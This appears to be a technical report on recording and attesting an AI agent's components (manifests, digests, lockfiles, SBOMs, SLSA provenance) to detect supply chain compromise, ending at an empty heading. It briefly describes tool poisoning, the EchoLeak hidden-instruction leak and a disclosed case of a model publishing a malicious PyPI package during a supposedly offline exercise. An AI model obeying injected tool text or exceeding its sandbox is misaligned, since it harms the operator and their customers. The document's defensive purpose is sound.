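# Recording and attesting the software and configuration of AI agents to detect supply chain compromise

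## What an agent is made of and what a comparison can show

In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions, such as looking up an order or sending a message, and other software carries them out. The organisation that runs an agent, its operator, usually writes only a small part of it. The model comes from one company, the code around it draws on freely published packages, and some of the tools may run on someone else's machines. An attacker who alters one of these parts at its source can change what the agent does without breaking into the operator's systems.

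Operators can record what their agent should consist of, so that after an incident an investigator can compare the agent with the record and look for parts that have changed. Engineers have long kept fixed baselines for conventional software and audited systems against them. Quessada-Vial (2026) argues in *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* that agents are a harder case because their behaviour also depends on prompts, skills, tools and elements that arise only while the agent runs.

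### The parts of a support agent

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, use the example of a customer support agent that looks up shoppers' past orders and then advises them. Suppose an online shop runs a version that can also issue refunds and send e-mail. A customer's question goes first to the scaffold, the code around the model that assembles its inputs, passes its requests to tools and returns the results. The scaffold combines the question with the system prompt, which holds the shop's standing instructions, and sends both to a hosted model. A provider runs this model, and the shop uses it over a network without access to its files. The model returns either an answer for the customer or a request to use a tool.

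Requests for tools go to a tool server, a program that provides them to an agent, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. The shop uses a local server on its own machines to read the order database and a remote one, owned by an e-mail company, to send messages. For refunds, the agent loads a skill, a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for one kind of task. The scaffold and the local tool server rely on software packages from public registries such as PyPI, which hosts Python packages. The shop bundles all this software into a container image, a packed set of files from which it starts each running copy of the agent. Permissions are the accounts, keys and limits that determine what the agent may do, such as refunding up to 50 dollars without a person's approval.

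| Part | Who controls it | Who can change it without telling the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The model provider | The provider, by updating the model behind an unchanged name |
| System prompt | The shop | Any employee or intruder with write access to the stored text |
| Scaffold | The shop, often on top of an outside framework | The framework's maintainers, through an update |
| Packages | Their maintainers, and the maintainers of whatever those packages depend on | Any of these people, or a thief of their credentials, if the shop installs new versions automatically |
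| Container image | The shop, on top of a base image from outside | The publisher of the base image, if the shop refers to it by a movable label |
| Local tool server | Its author writes it; the shop holds the installed copy | The author, if the shop fetches the newest version at each start |
| Remote tool server | The e-mail company | The e-mail company, at any time |
| Skill | Its author writes it; the shop holds the installed copy | The author, through an update, or anyone who can write to the folder that holds it |
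| Permissions | The shop and the services that issue its keys | An administrator, or a service that widens what an existing key allows |

Most changes of the kind in the last column are ordinary maintenance, but they can still alter behaviour a great deal. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model without changing the name, and the model became excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues report that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. In May 2025 an edit to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

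Tool servers need more attention than ordinary packages. Each one gives the model a tool definition for every tool, with a name, a description and an input format. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) stresses that these definitions directly affect how the agent plans and which tools it uses. If someone added a sentence to the e-mail company's description of its sending tool, telling the model to copy every message to a second address, the agent might comply even though no file at the shop had changed. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. *@skills* (2026) cites a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers in which 5.5% had tool-poisoning vulnerabilities, which does not mean that they had been attacked.

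Skills also reach the model as text. According to *@skills*, an agent typically acquires a skill by copying it into a particular folder. At the start of each session, the agent puts the skill's name and description into the system prompt, so even an unused skill adds text to the model's instructions. The model loads the skill's full instructions when a request seems to call for them. Developers and users find skills in public registries such as ClawHub and skills.sh. *MalSkills* (2026) notes that a skill can lead an agent to run commands and make network requests.

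A list of an agent's parts leaves out how they connect. *AgentFlow* (2026) argues that an inventory should also cover which agents can use which tools, which tools can reach which resources, and which safeguards apply before high-impact actions. For example, the shop's e-mail tool does little harm in an agent that cannot read orders, but an agent that can read them could use the tool to send customer data outside the shop.

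### The basic terms

A supply chain compromise is an attack that reaches a system through a component, supplier or update channel it relies on. For example, an attacker could alter a release of a package that the shop's scaffold installs. *T1195 Supply Chain Compromise* (Center for Threat-Informed Defense), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's catalogue of attackers' techniques, defines it as manipulation of products or their delivery before the final consumer receives them, at any stage from development tools and source code to updates and shipment. *SCRM*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, also refers to implants that attackers insert before installation. These definitions fit agents less well, because the shop never installs the remote tool server its agent uses. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists agentic supply chain vulnerabilities among its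 ten main risks for agents and notes that attackers can poison some components while the agent is running.

Attackers with stolen publishing credentials cause some of these compromises, and insiders cause others. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, gives an example of each. At Codecov, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file for users to download, and at SushiSwap, a contractor with access to the code redirected cryptocurrency to themselves. In 2026, AI agents under test became another cause. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI during an exercise that was supposed to have no internet access. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems.

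That hour is part of the package's exposure window, the period during which a compromised component could have been installed or used. The window lasts longer on any machine that keeps running its compromised copy.

The reference state is the recorded description of what the agent should consist of, for instance "order-lookup server, version 2.3.1, recorded on 1 September". It is kept in the manifest, a file that lists each component with its source, exact version, digest and time of recording. The observed state is what an investigator finds, or can reconstruct, about the agent at a given time, such as the files in the container that was running on 20 September. Drift is any change in a component after the shop recorded it, whether harmless or malicious. For the comparison to work, the manifest must list the resolved version, which is the exact version the shop installed. A permitted range,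 such as "any version 2", is not enough, and neither is a mutable reference, which is a name such as "latest" that the supplier can later point at different contents.

A digest is a short fingerprint that a hash function computes from a file's contents. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one letter gives an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 digest as a given one.

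A digest identifies contents but not their author, so a publisher adds a signature, a value computed from the contents with a secret key, which anyone can check with the matching public key. If the order-lookup server's author signs version 2.3.1, the shop can confirm that whoever holds the author's key approved exactly that file. The signature alone does not show what the approval meant. SLSA's *Software attestations* points out that a bare signature might indicate who produced a file or that the file is fit for some purpose, so the signer and checker have to agree on the meaning beforehand.

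An attestation removes the ambiguity because it is a signed, checkable claim about a piece of software or a running system. In SLSA's model, the signed statement consists mainly of a subject, which identifies the software, usually by digest, and a predicate, which contains the claim. For example, a test laboratory could attest that the file with a given digest passed a malware scan on 30 August. Provenance is an attestation of where, from what source and by what build process someone made the software. For the order-lookup server, it might record that a certain build service produced the file from a certain revision of the public source code. Publishers can enter such statements in a transparency log, a public record where anyone can see additions and nobody can remove or alter an entry unnoticed. If the author later replaced the provenance for version 2.3.1, the original entry would still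 be in the log.

SLSA distinguishes software attestation from the "remote attestation" of trusted computing, in which hardware signs evidence about what a machine is running. Both rely on signatures that an outsider can check, but a third use of the word does not. In the *Self Attestation Common Form* (2024) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, a software producer declares that it follows secure development practices. Federal agencies had to obtain this declaration before using the producer's software. The White House budget office withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026, according to the legal alert *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026), though ExecutiveGov reports that agencies may still choose to use the form. The declaration may matter to a buyer or a court, but it contains no digest that an investigator could compare with a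 file.

### Three comparisons

Suppose in late September customers' order details start arriving at an address that nobody at the shop recognises. The investigator can start by comparing the observed state with the reference state. This means computing the digest of each package in the running container, reading the current system prompt, fetching the tool definitions from both tool servers, and checking each against its line in the manifest. The comparison reveals drift, but not anything that was already present when the shop made the record. An attacker who could rewrite the manifest can also make the comparison show no drift.

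The investigator can also check the observed state against lists of package versions, digests and server addresses that others have identified as malicious. This check needs no manifest, and it can catch a package that was bad from the day the shop first installed it. But somebody has to find the problem first, which can take months. The earliest of the intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 dated from April, and the two affected organisations the company managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. The check also can't be used on the shop's own system prompt, because no public list will ever cover it.

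To test the record itself, the investigator compares the manifest with an independent source: the registry's published digest, an entry in a transparency log, the supplier's provenance, or a fresh build from the public source code. A discrepancy suggests that someone altered the manifest or that the shop received a different file from the one the supplier meant to release. According to SLSA, provenance would have shown that the file in the Codecov case had not come from the expected source in the expected way. A match is stronger evidence when the source is more independent. A registry that served a malicious file will usually publish that file's correct digest, so the manifest would match the registry but might not match a fresh build from source.

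All three comparisons can detect changes only in the parts they examine. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) divides an agent into seven layers and states this as a formal proposition. If a defence's output depends only on material from one layer, and an attack's payload lies entirely in another, the defence receives the same input whether or not the attack takes place, so it cannot raise the probability of detection. The result follows almost immediately from its assumptions, and real attacks often leave traces in several layers. It is still a useful warning for the shop, because matching digests for every package would not show whether a tool description on the e-mail company's server had been rewritten.

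### Four findings

The investigator reaches one of four findings for each component. The component may match, as when the digest of the order-lookup server equals the one in the manifest. It may show an explained change, where the digest differs but the shop's change log contains an approved upgrade and the new digest agrees with the supplier's provenance. It may show an unexplained change, such as a new sentence in the e-mail tool's description that neither the e-mail company's release notes nor the shop's own records mention. Or the investigator may find that they cannot tell whether the component changed, because one side of the comparison is missing.

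The hosted model usually falls into the last group. The shop has no digest of the model's files and cannot compute one, so an unchanged model name in the logs does not count as a match. Reporting it as one would hide the possibility that the provider had replaced the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. An unexplained change needs further investigation but is not yet evidence of an attack, because suppliers often make changes without announcing them.

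Even a match shows only that two things are the same. A digest does not show what a file does when it runs, and if an operator recorded a malicious version, later checks will keep matching it. An explained change can also be malicious, since someone who steals a publishing account can issue a malicious release with a normal version number and valid paperwork. SLSA, by its own description, does not assess code quality, address producers who deliberately make malicious software, or extend a package's security level to its dependencies.

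Even an agent whose components are all unchanged may be unsafe. The same model can give different outputs for the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026, *AI Identity*). An attacker also may not need to alter any component. Ezell and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as shipped by Microsoft, through which hidden instructions in an e-mail could make the assistant reveal confidential data.

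## Recording versions, settings and dependency sources

The shop can compare its agent with a reference state only if somebody recorded that state before the incident. To make the manifest, the shop lists the components, resolves every version, fetches the files, computes their digests, notes where and when it obtained them, and stores the result out of the agent's reach. Each step depends on the one before.

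### From component list to stored record

The list should come from the running agent as well as its design documents, because developers often connect a tool or add a package without updating the documents. The shop can print the packages installed in the container, query each tool server for its tools, and list the folder the agent loads skills from. It then replaces every version range and mutable reference with a resolved version. For the container image, it looks up the digest that the label "stable" points to that day.

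Next, the shop downloads each file and computes the digest itself, so that the manifest describes the file the shop received. Copying the registry's published digest would be quicker, but the downloaded file may not match it. If the shop records both digests, a mismatch immediately reveals a corrupted or substituted download.

A name and version do not always identify a file, because an attacker can publish a package in a public registry under the same name as a company's private one. Recording the source distinguishes the two. Recording the download time shows whether the shop downloaded a package while a malicious release was available.

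The shop should store the finished manifest where neither the agent nor the accounts it uses can write. Many agents can run commands, so an attacker who controls one could otherwise make it rewrite the record of its own parts. The shop should add each new record without overwriting earlier ones. It can also sign the manifest so that later readers can detect a forged copy.

### Ranges, lockfiles and indirect dependencies

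Suppose the shop builds its scaffold on Agent Framework, Microsoft's free Python package for building agents, and permits any 1.26 release (`==1.26.*`). On 16 November 2026 this resolves to version 1.26.0, which came out four days earlier, according to Microsoft's *agent-framework 1.26.0* (2026). If Microsoft released 1.26.1 the next day, the shop's next build could install it without anyone at the shop editing anything. Microsoft published 32 more releases in the 32 weeks after version 1.0.0, and six of them were small corrective releases that a range like this would allow.

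Writing `==1.26.0` would fix the version of that package and of its only direct dependency, agent-framework-core, which it also fixes at 1.26.0. But Microsoft's *agent-framework-core 1.26.0* (2026) permits any version 2 of pydantic, a library that checks data, and any version of regex, a text-matching library, from 2024.11.6 onwards. The shop never chose these indirect dependencies but still runs them. A thief who stole the publishing credentials for regex could reach the shop's agent through a new release of that library, without any change to either Microsoft package.

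An upgrade can also loosen these limits. Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's notes for 1.26.0, a release that widened the permitted ranges in eleven of the framework's packages, for example to admit version 2 of the database DuckDB. The shop might therefore receive new major versions of several other libraries by changing one line in its requirements.

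A lockfile solves most of this problem. The package manager, the program that installs packages, chooses versions that satisfy all the ranges and records in the lockfile the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency. Many lockfile formats also include digests. In a lockfile published by Apache, the entry for aiohappyeyeballs, a small networking library, gives version 2.6.1, the registry, and two downloadable files, a source archive and a ready-to-install file. Each file has its own address, size, upload time and SHA-256 digest, so the manifest has to show which of the two the shop installed.

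A lockfile can also cover several versions of Python, with different packages for each. Microsoft notes that the standard installation includes powerfx on Python 3.14 but leaves it out on 3.15. The shop should therefore record its exact Python version and the packages actually installed, in addition to the lockfile. It should also set the installer to enforce the lockfile. Python's standard installer, pip, can reject any file whose digest is not listed, but developers have to switch this mode on.

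### Settings and text

An agent's settings can change its behaviour as much as a new package can, and some of them are not in any file. Agent Framework looks for credentials in a fixed order, and Microsoft warns that if the environment holds keys for both OpenAI and Azure, the generic client uses OpenAI unless the code explicitly asks for Azure. Someone could therefore send the shop's customer conversations to a different provider by adding one environment variable. Defaults can change too. Version 1.26.0 introduced a default 30-second limit on code that agents run through one of the framework's add-ons. The manifest should therefore record all settings in force, including defaults and environment variables, but omit secret values.

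Instructions and configuration files have their own supply chain because developers copy them from one another. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 10,008 public code repositories and found that 10.1% of the agent configuration paths were exact copies of files in independent repositories. In about three quarters of the copied pairs, the two files belonged to different organisations. The files rarely included a note of their origin, so the shop should record the source of any text it copies.

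Hashing configuration files raises a practical difficulty. Many settings are in JSON, a common text format for structured data, in which the order of the entries and the spaces between them make no difference to the meaning. A program would read the same settings from both of these files:

```json
{"temperature": 0.2, "refund_limit": 50}
```

```json
{
  "refund_limit": 50,
  "temperature": 0.2
}
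```

Their digests nevertheless differ, because a hash function works on the bytes of the file. Even an invisible character is enough, as the smallest possible JSON settings file shows:

| Contents of the file | SHA-256 digest begins |
|---|---|
| `{}` | 44136fa355b3678a |
| `{}` followed by a line break | ca3d163bab055381 |

An editor that adds a line break when saving would therefore make every file it saved appear changed. Converting each file to a standard form before hashing prevents this. RFC 8785 defines such a form for JSON. It sorts the entries by name, removes the spaces between them, and fixes how to write numbers and text. Both files above become `{"refund_limit":50,"temperature":0.2}` and have the same digest. RFC 8785 also excludes files that contain the same entry twice, which is useful because two programs may use different copies.

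The shop should not tidy its system prompt in this way. Madatha cites several studies in which small formatting differences strongly affected language models' behavior, so a change in spacing could alter what the agent does. The digest of any text that reaches the model should cover the exact bytes the scaffold sends.

### The shop's manifest

The following manifest describes the shop's agent on 16 November. Angle brackets mark values that the shop's software would fill in, and NO DIGEST marks a field that the shop cannot hash.

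```yaml
manifest: support-agent
record: 14
previous_record: sha256:<digest of record 13>
recorded_at: 2026-11-16T09:20:00Z
recorded_by: release job on the shop's build server
recording_tools: <name and exact version of each tool>
reason: scaffold moved to agent-framework 1.26
text_form: RFC 8785 for JSON, exact bytes for all other text

container_image:
  source: the shop's image registry
  label: support-agent:stable          # mutable reference
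  resolved: sha256:<digest of the image>
  base_image: sha256:<digest of the base image>
  python: <exact 3.14 release>

scaffold:
  source: the shop's code repository
  commit: <full identifier of the revision>
  settings: sha256:<all settings in force, defaults included>
  environment: sha256:<variables and values, secrets left out>

packages:
  lockfile: sha256:<lockfile, copy kept with this record>
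  installed: sha256:<list of installed packages, copy kept>
  agent-framework:
    permitted: "==1.26.*"
    resolved: 1.26.0
    source: PyPI
    file: agent_framework-1.26.0-py3-none-any.whl
    fetched_at: 2026-11-16T09:04:11Z
    digest: sha256:<digest of that file>
  agent-framework-core:
    permitted: "==1.26.0"              # set by agent-framework
    resolved: 1.26.0
    source: PyPI
    fetched_at: 2026-11-16T09:04:12Z
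    digest: sha256:<digest of the installed file>
  all_others: one entry each in the lockfile

system_prompt:
  source: the shop's prompt store, revision 41
  digest: sha256:<exact text sent to the model>

local_tool_server:
  name: order-lookup
  source: PyPI
  resolved: 2.3.1
  fetched_at: 2026-09-01T08:30:02Z
  digest: sha256:<digest of the installed file>
  start_command: sha256:<command and its options>
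  tool_definitions: sha256:<definitions received, copy kept>

remote_tool_server:
  name: mail
  source: the e-mail company
  address: mcp.mail-company.example
  server_code: NO DIGEST
  version: NO DIGEST (server reports 5.2)
  tool_definitions: sha256:<definitions received, copy kept>
  definitions_received_at: 2026-11-16T09:12:40Z

skill:
  name: refunds
  source: ClawHub
  resolved: 1.4.0
  fetched_at: 2026-10-02T13:15:27Z
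  files: sha256:<list of every file and its digest, copy kept>

hosted_model:
  source: the model provider
  alias: support-model-latest          # mutable reference
  resolved: NO DIGEST (provider reports 2026-10-20)
  model_files: NO DIGEST
  provider_filters_and_settings: NO DIGEST
  temperature: 0.2
  seed: not set

permissions:
  refund_limit_without_approval: 50 USD
  key_identifiers: [orders-read-07, refunds-03, mail-send-02]
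  access_rules: sha256:<rules exported from each service>
  enforcement_by_services: NO DIGEST
```

The six fields without a digest all describe things on other companies' machines, so the shop can record only what each company reported and when. It can hash the tool definitions that the remote server sent, but the digest shows only which text arrived at 09:12:40 that morning. The server could send different text to the next customer session.

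An explicit mark is better than a blank, which a later reader might mistake for an oversight or even a match. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) describes an inventory generator that similarly labels each value as declared by someone, inferred by the tool or unresolved, and attaches a pointer to the evidence.

When one digest covers several files, as with the skill, the shop also keeps a list of the individual files' digests. Without that list, an investigator could see that the skill had changed but not which file.

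### What investigators need besides the manifest

The manifest describes the agent's parts but not its actions. Ezell and colleagues set out what developers and the organisations that deploy agents should put in an incident report, and what they should keep in case an investigator asks for it. They also distinguish information that points to a cause from information that mainly helps someone reconstruct the incident by rerunning the agent under the same conditions.

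| Item | Where it belongs | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model and system version | Incident report | Reconstruction, and linking incidents that involve the same system |
| Temperature and random seeds, if not sensitive | Incident report | Reconstruction |
| Tool identity and version | Incident report | Finding causes |
| Change logs for each model version and for the scaffold | Kept for investigators | Finding causes |
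| Tool state before, during and after use | Kept for investigators | Finding causes |
| Complete inputs and outputs of the model and other components | Kept in full, with a redacted version in the report | Both |
| Access to the same model version and scaffold code | Arranged for serious incidents | Reconstruction |

Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is, and a seed is a number that makes random choices repeatable. Tool state is the condition of whatever the tool acts on, such as the contents of a shopping basket. It can change from minute to minute, so it belongs in the activity log, not the manifest. Ezell and colleagues also suggest that reports link to archived copies of a tool's public documentation from the time of the incident, since the current page may describe a later version.

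In supply chain cases, the two uses overlap more than the table suggests. An exact version number helps an investigator rerun the agent, but it can also identify the cause directly if that version is on a list of malicious releases. The scheme is a proposal drawn from practice in fields such as aviation. When Ezell and colleagues applied it to EchoLeak, there was too little public information to establish how and why the assistant had complied with the hidden instructions.

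### Bills of materials and configuration records

The shop can use existing formats for some of its manifest. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of the components in a piece of software, and its main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require SBOMs for software products on the EU market from December 2027.

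*sbom-unifier* (2026) distinguishes SBOMs by the stage at which they describe software (design, source, build or runtime) and notes that source SBOMs are widely used. A source SBOM for the shop would list the packages that the shop's code requires, but it could miss anything the base image added. A build or runtime SBOM is closer to what an investigator will later find in the container.

Both main formats now have extensions for AI. According to Koch, CycloneDX's machine-learning bill of materials and the AI profiles of SPDX add models, datasets, frameworks, configurations and provenance. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) extends CycloneDX 1.5 with a field for the SHA-256 digest of the model file. The field suits an operator who runs a downloaded model, but the shop would have to leave it empty.

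Several papers propose inventories for agent-specific components. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) defines a bill of materials for skills, compatible with CycloneDX 1.6, that records each skill's version, content digest, declared permissions and resolved dependencies. *MCP Pitfall Lab* proposes one for tool servers that covers tool descriptions, high-risk parameters and points where a person must approve an action. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* adds system prompts and initial memory contents. For hosted models, whose digests operators cannot compute, it proposes a certificate from the provider instead.

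*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a modest format that would suit the shop. It links to the SBOM for package details and to the AI inventory for model details, and adds the agent's tools, memory, approval requirements and degree of autonomy. A program can compare two versions of the record and flag changes such as a removed approval step.

A configuration record describes an approved arrangement of parts and preserves each approved version, whereas an SBOM lists what software contains. Quessada-Vial argues that SBOMs and provenance do not represent an agent's prompts, skills, tools and policies as one connected system. She compared five commercial and open-source platforms for managing AI applications, including LangSmith and Langfuse. All five keep versions of prompts, but none has a built-in, unchangeable baseline of the whole configuration. An operator who relies on such a platform may therefore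 be able to recover the system prompt used on 16 November without knowing which skill or package versions ran with it.

### How complete the generated inventories are

Operators usually generate SBOMs with a tool, and different tools produce different SBOMs for the same project. Prado and colleagues ran three popular tools, Syft, Trivy and cdxgen, on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. They created a fresh lockfile for each project and measured how many of the lockfile's packages appeared in each tool's output. They also ran the tools without the lockfiles.

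| Measure | Syft | Trivy | cdxgen |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript packages found, with lockfiles | 43.78% | 32.71% | 98.72% |
| Rust packages found, with lockfiles | 100% | 83.85% | 99.34% |
| Rust packages found, without lockfiles | 0% | 0% | 3.2% |
| JavaScript components with a digest | 0% | 0% | 98.2% |
| Rust components with a digest | 0% | 0% | 97.8% |

The JavaScript figures are low largely because Syft and Trivy tend to leave out development dependencies, the packages that programmers use to build and test software. In one project, Syft reported all 2,249 production packages and none of the 4,930 development packages. However, it included development packages in projects that used a different package manager. The omission can be serious for an investigator, because a malicious build tool can alter the finished agent without being part of it.

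Other gaps were plain mistakes. Trivy removed one development package but kept a dependency that only that package had needed, and listed it as a direct dependency of the project. Cdxgen ignored every lockfile in a folder named "examples".

An earlier study, *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025), reached a more favourable result, with Syft and Trivy matching the true list of dependencies completely when they had lockfiles. The two studies may have defined that list differently, since Prado and colleagues deliberately included development packages. Their tests did not cover Python, so the percentages are a poor guide to how the tools would handle the shop's scaffold. The need for a lockfile probably applies to Python too, because Syft and Trivy produced empty inventories without one in both languages tested.

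The missing digests matter more for the shop than the missing packages, because an inventory with only names and versions would look the same if an attacker replaced a file without changing its version number. CISA's 2025 draft of minimum SBOM contents would make the component digest a standard element, yet two of the three tools supplied none in these tests. The shop should check that its SBOM contains digests, or take them from the lockfile and the downloaded files.

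Tools also name the same package differently. In one project that used "react-dom" as an alias for another package, cdxgen and Trivy reported the alias, while Syft reported the package's real name. Comparing an old inventory from one tool with a new one from another would produce false signs of drift, so the shop's manifest records the name and version of each recording tool.

### When to make a new record and how long to keep it

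The shop needs a new record each time it builds or deploys the agent and each time someone changes the system prompt, a skill or a permission. The remote tool server and the hosted model can change without any of these events, so the shop should also fetch the tool definitions and note the reported model version on a schedule, or at the start of every session if the overhead is acceptable. Each session's activity log should include the number of the record that applies to that session. Two versions of the agent may run side by side during a gradual upgrade, and without that number an investigator could not tell which one had issued a disputed refund.

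A manifest takes up a few kilobytes, so years of daily manifests need very little storage. The files it lists need more, but the shop can store each distinct file once and refer to it by digest. Keeping the files is worthwhile because nobody can recreate a lost file from its digest, and registries do not keep everything available. When Prado and colleagues tried fresh installs of the projects in their study, 55 of 2,105 JavaScript projects and 85 of 1,361 Rust projects failed, mainly because maintainers had withdrawn packages or version requirements conflicted.

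Activity logs are more expensive and sensitive than the other records because they grow with every conversation and contain customers' messages and orders. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation begins. They suggest longer periods for agents with more dangerous powers, such as access to accounts for online purchases. They report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it. The intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 went back to April, so a 30-day log would no longer have covered the earliest of them. A shop that relies on its provider's logs should find out how long the provider keeps them and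 keep its own copy if it needs them for longer.

Longer storage increases the harm a leak could do. Replacing names with codes reduces the risk but may not remove it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites research on attacks that identify people in such data. The manifest contains little personal information, but the configuration text stored with it may include secrets. Madatha's search for strings that look like credentials had a hit rate of 3.18% in the sample of agent configurations. The shop should scan the text for such strings before storing a copy. It should also restrict who can read the manifest, because it would give an attacker a list of software to target.

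The EU AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on organisations that use the systems. These duties were due to start applying in August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

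An agent that answers shoppers and issues small refunds would not normally count as high-risk, so the shop can probably choose its own period. An operator that does fall under these articles could comply and still lack a usable manifest, because Article 12 covers events during operation and does not require digests of packages or prompts. Such an operator has a further reason to prepare one, because the Act's reporting deadlines leave little time to work out which versions were running. Sidhu and colleagues list these deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious incidents.

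## Signatures and build records for software packages

The digests in the shop's manifest cannot show that a package was already malicious when the shop recorded it, but provenance sometimes can. Attacks on three sets of packages in 2026 showed that how much provenance helps depends on where the attacker gained access.

### How a build gets its signature

Suppose the author of the order-lookup server publishes it from GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs. A file in the author's repository, called a workflow, lists the commands that build the package and upload it to PyPI. Three projects contribute to the signature. in-toto provides the format of the signed statement, SLSA defines what a provenance statement contains, and Sigstore runs the services that issue certificates and log signatures. When the author releases version 2.3.1, the process runs as follows:

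1. GitHub starts the job and gives it an identity token, a short-lived signed message that names the repository, workflow, commit and run. The token follows OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service vouch for an identity to another.
2. The job generates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks GitHub's signature on the token and returns a certificate that ties the key to that workflow. The certificate expires after ten minutes.
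3. The job computes the digest of the finished package, writes a statement linking that digest to the commit and workflow, signs the statement with the secret key, and discards the key.
4. The job enters the signature in Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, and receives proof of the entry.
5. The job uploads the package and the signed statement to the registry, where users can download both and check one against the other.

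The author never stores a signing key, so no one can steal it later. However, the certificate has nearly always expired by the time a user checks it, so the user needs a trusted timestamp, from the log or a separate time-stamping service, to confirm that the job signed during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid.

The in-toto format can also hold claims about other steps, such as a test or a code review. Publishers of downloadable models can sign their files with the same Sigstore services.

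Users should not have to take the log's operator at its word, since a dishonest operator or an intruder might want to delete an entry. Rekor therefore arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, in which each digest covers the two digests below it. For four entries with digests a, b, c and d, the top digest is

H( H(a, b), H(c, d) )

where H is the hash function. To confirm that the log contains c, a user needs only d and H(a, b). From these the user can recompute the top digest and compare it with the one the operator signed. In a log of a million entries, 20 digests are enough. A similar proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. An operator could still show different trees to different people, so independent monitors compare the signed top digests that they receive.

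The log accepts both honest and malicious entries, so maintainers benefit from it mainly if they watch for unexpected statements made in their project's name.

### What the SLSA build levels claim

SLSA grades builds by how hard it would be to falsify their provenance.

| Build level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The package has provenance that describes how its producer built it, though this may be incomplete or unsigned | Helps people find mistakes and locate the source, but is easy to forge |
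| 2 | The build runs on a hosted service, which generates and signs the provenance | Exposes changes made after the build, and impostor packages from other repositories |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds, so that no build can poison a cache another build uses, influence a later build, or reach the key that signs provenance | Also prevents interference between builds, and forgery from inside a build |

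SLSA (2026) explains that at level 2, users still have to trust every developer who can influence the build. Level 3 moves that trust to the platform. On GitHub, a project currently reaches level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing its own, so its users also have to trust whoever controls that workflow. Even level 3 covers the build but not the source code.

### A provenance statement and how to check it

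TanStack publishes popular open-source libraries for web applications on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) prints the main fields of the provenance for one TanStack release. The version below shortens the addresses and adds the omitted standard fields in angle brackets.

```yaml
subject:
  name: <package and version>
  digest: sha512:<digest of the published file>
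predicateType: SLSA provenance, version 1
predicate:
  buildDefinition:
    buildType: GitHub Actions workflow, version 1
    externalParameters:
      workflow:
        repository: TanStack/router
        ref: refs/heads/main            # the main branch
        path: .github/workflows/release.yml
    resolvedDependencies:
      gitCommit: <revision of the source code>
  runDetails:
    builder: GitHub-hosted runner       # a temporary machine
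    metadata:
      invocationId: run 25691781302, attempt 1
```

A valid signature means little until the user compares these fields with what they expected. Anyone with a GitHub account can obtain a valid signature for a package that they build from their own repository. The user should therefore write down a policy for each package before installing it. For TanStack's packages, it might look like this:

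| Check | Required result |
|---|---|
| Signature and certificate | Both valid, with a certificate that Fulcio issued to a GitHub Actions workflow |
| Log entry | Present, with a signing time inside the certificate's ten minutes |
| Subject digest | Equal to the digest of the file the user downloaded |
| Repository | TanStack/router |
| Workflow and branch | release.yml on the main branch |
| Builder | GitHub-hosted runner |
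| Outcome of the run | Successful, including the publishing step |
| No statement at all | Refuse the package if earlier releases had one |

Kurmi's example came from a malicious release whose provenance satisfied every item in this policy except the outcome of the run. The provenance statement does not record that outcome, so the user has to look it up on GitHub. According to SLSA, standard tools for checking provenance do not do this.

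The shop should keep the signed statement and the results of these checks with its manifest. These records also show which packages normally have provenance.

### Releases that bypassed the build

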